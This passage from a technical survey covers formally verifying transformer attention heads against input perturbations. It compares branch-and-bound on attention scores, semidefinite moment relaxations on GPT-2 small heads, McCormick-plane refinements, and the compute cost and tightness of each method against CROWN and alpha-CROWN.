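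On 500 digit images, branching raised the number of proofs for three networks with a single self-attention layer: from 444 to 450 on the smallest, from 388 to 455 on the medium one and from 176 to 232 on the largest. The paper reports no ReLU-only run for these networks, so it is unknown how much the products contributed.

### Splitting the scores of GPT-2 heads

Ataei combined branch-and-bound with the moment relaxation of a full attention head. Each step splits one key's score interval in half, recomputes the bounds on all attention weights, and solves a semidefinite program for each half. The method discards a half when its bound does not exceed the output for some known input, or when the solver proves that the half contains no input.

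The main test used all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on one prompt, with the fifth token as a varying query and a relative radius of 0.01. Ataei measured the relative bracket, the distance from the certified bound to the best output found, divided by the output's range. With 24 semidefinite solves per head, the median bracket fell from 0.087 to 0.020. On the 24 hardest heads at a relative radius of 0.002, it fell from 0.037 to 0.0049. The best output found did not change, so the whole reduction came from a tighter bound.

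These runs always cut the key with the largest slack in the straight-line bound on its exponential. This rule wastes solves on keys with low values, whose slack cannot raise the output. A better rule uses the three-term bound on the gap, which takes the values into account and needs no semidefinite program. For each key, it computes this bound on the two halves that a cut would produce, then cuts the key whose larger result is smallest. On 72 of the heads, it reached a median bracket of 0.013, compared with 0.029 for the slack rule.

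As the score intervals shrink, the terms for the softmax and for the products of weights and values go to zero. The score term, $\eta R$, does not, because $\eta$ depends on the sizes of the query and key perturbations and not on the score intervals. For example, suppose the score is $uu'$, with $u$ and $u'$ in $[-1, 1]$, and the piece contains scores of at least 0.4. In a moment matrix, the means of $u$ and $u'$ can both be 0 while the entry for their product is 0.5. This matrix satisfies the constraint on the score, even though the score at $u = u' = 0$ is 0. The relaxation can therefore combine the attention pattern of one input with the token values of another.

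When the query is fixed, $\eta$ is zero, so enough branching on the scores brings the bound as close to the true worst case as desired. When the query varies, reducing $\eta$ requires splitting the perturbation balls themselves, and covering a 64-dimensional ball with balls of half its radius takes at least $2^{64}$ of them, by comparison of volumes. This is not yet a serious obstacle at a relative radius of 0.01, because the bilinear term's contribution is part of the remaining bracket, which is small.

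### Two planes as one ReLU

Choosing better planes can also tighten the bounds from bound propagation, without any cutting. The optimized version of the ReLU-based refinement by Liu and colleagues minimizes $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the certified lead of the correct label, and stops as soon as $m$ is positive.

On six-layer models, the simpler version, which picks one of the two McCormick planes by a rule, certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as those from the fixed planes. The optimized version's radii were up to 3.6 times as large. Any gain from the rule is surprising, because the printed formulas always produce a tie. The program may use tighter ranges than the formulas, or break ties in a way the paper does not describe.

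Since the refinement writes the larger plane with a ReLU, a verifier could also branch on that ReLU, though neither version does so. In the rescaled variables $s$ and $t$, branching splits the square along the diagonal $s + t = 0$, with a different plane the larger on each side. The largest gap of a single plane then falls from $4\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$ to $\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$, the same as when both planes are used at once. Branching on the same ReLU again doesn't help, because it is already linear on each side. To reduce the gap further, the verifier must narrow the ranges of the factors.

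### The cost of the lifted certificate

Ataei's relaxation gets its accuracy from a large matrix whose variables are the perturbations of all the tokens the head attends to and those tokens' attention weights. The solve times below are medians on four processor threads, with a varying query.

| Query position, counted from zero | Keys | Lifted dimension | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 965 | 22 s |
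| 8 | 9 | 1,737 | 115 s |
| 12 | 13 | 2,509 | 382 s |

The dimension grows by a factor of 2.6 from the first row to the last, and the solve time grows by a factor of 17, close to the cube of 2.6. If this growth continued, one solve with 100 keys would take about two days.

These dimensions have already been reduced. A head uses each 768-entry token only through its query, key and value, which have 64 entries each, so any part of the perturbation that changes none of these has no effect on the output. The rest lies in a subspace of at most 192 dimensions, and a ball projected onto that subspace is a ball of the same radius. Ataei proves that working in this subspace changes neither the true worst case nor the certified bound. The reduction cuts the number of matrix entries by a factor of about 16 and, if time grows with the cube of the dimension, the solve time by a factor of about 60.

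The software also has to handle the matrix directly. One modelling tool turned every matrix entry into a separate equality constraint, about 1.5 million for nine keys, and ran out of memory at 186 gigabytes. The direct formulation needed less than 18 gigabytes.

A further reduction would replace the single matrix with a smaller one for each key. Each smaller matrix would contain only the constant, the query, that key and its attention weight, and would have at most 386 rows, so the total size would grow linearly with the number of keys. The second-order bound on the gap still holds, but Ataei did not measure how much accuracy the smaller matrices lose in practice.

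*Local-to-Global Exactness of SDP Relaxations for Sparse QCQPs* (Kojima, Kim and Arima, 2026) uses a matrix completion theorem to replace one large semidefinite constraint with smaller ones on overlapping blocks. The replacement loses nothing if the pattern of blocks is chordal, meaning that every loop of four or more linked variables has a link between two variables that are not adjacent in the loop. The per-key blocks have this property because they share only the constant and the query, so splitting the matrix does not by itself loosen the bound. Any loss comes from constraints that no longer fit into a single block, such as $\sum_j a_ja_l = a_l$, which links the attention weights of different keys.

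The solver's answer still needs the correction for solver error described earlier to become a safe dual bound. This correction grows with the limit on the trace of the moment matrix. For a full head, Ataei first scales each row by its largest possible size, so the limit is only 11 for five keys: one for each ball, one for each attention weight and one for the constant.

This correction also saves time, because it is valid for any approximate solution and so lets the solver stop early. Looser tolerances made the GPT-2 solves five times faster, and the safe value was typically only $2 \times 10^{-7}$ above the solver's value.

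### What the computing time buys

The table compares time and accuracy for a single GPT-2 head, with the fifth token as a varying query and a relative radius of 0.01. The last row covers one prompt instead of five, and its time is estimated from 24 solves at the median of 22 seconds each.

| Method | Time per head | Median relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 0.01 to 0.02 s | 217% |
| α-CROWN | 0.2 to 0.7 s | 172% |
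| First-order certificate | up to seconds | 27% |
| Moment relaxation | 22 s | 9.8% |
| Moment relaxation with score branching | about 9 min | 2.0% |

The first-order certificate offers the best tradeoff between tightness and computation at this radius, but at a relative radius of 0.001, CROWN is both faster and tighter. The moment relaxation cuts the gap by a factor of almost three, and score branching then cuts it by a further factor of more than four, for 24 times the computation. Branching on all 144 heads would take about 21 hours, and each certificate would still cover only one head at one query position.

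For whole networks, tuning the planes is the most practical way to tighten the bounds on products. It helps most in deep models but takes tens of times as much computation as using fixed planes. Branching is worth its 300 seconds per image when the network has ReLUs to split. Designing the network to normalize queries and keys to a fixed length confines every score to a fixed interval, which shrinks the bounding set before verification starts.

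If the application allows a fixed query, these relaxations are unnecessary for a single head. The exact worst case then takes a median of 0.13 seconds to compute, compared with 10 seconds for the moment relaxation. The time grows linearly with the number of keys. In a test with eight-dimensional tokens, ten thousand keys took 115 seconds.
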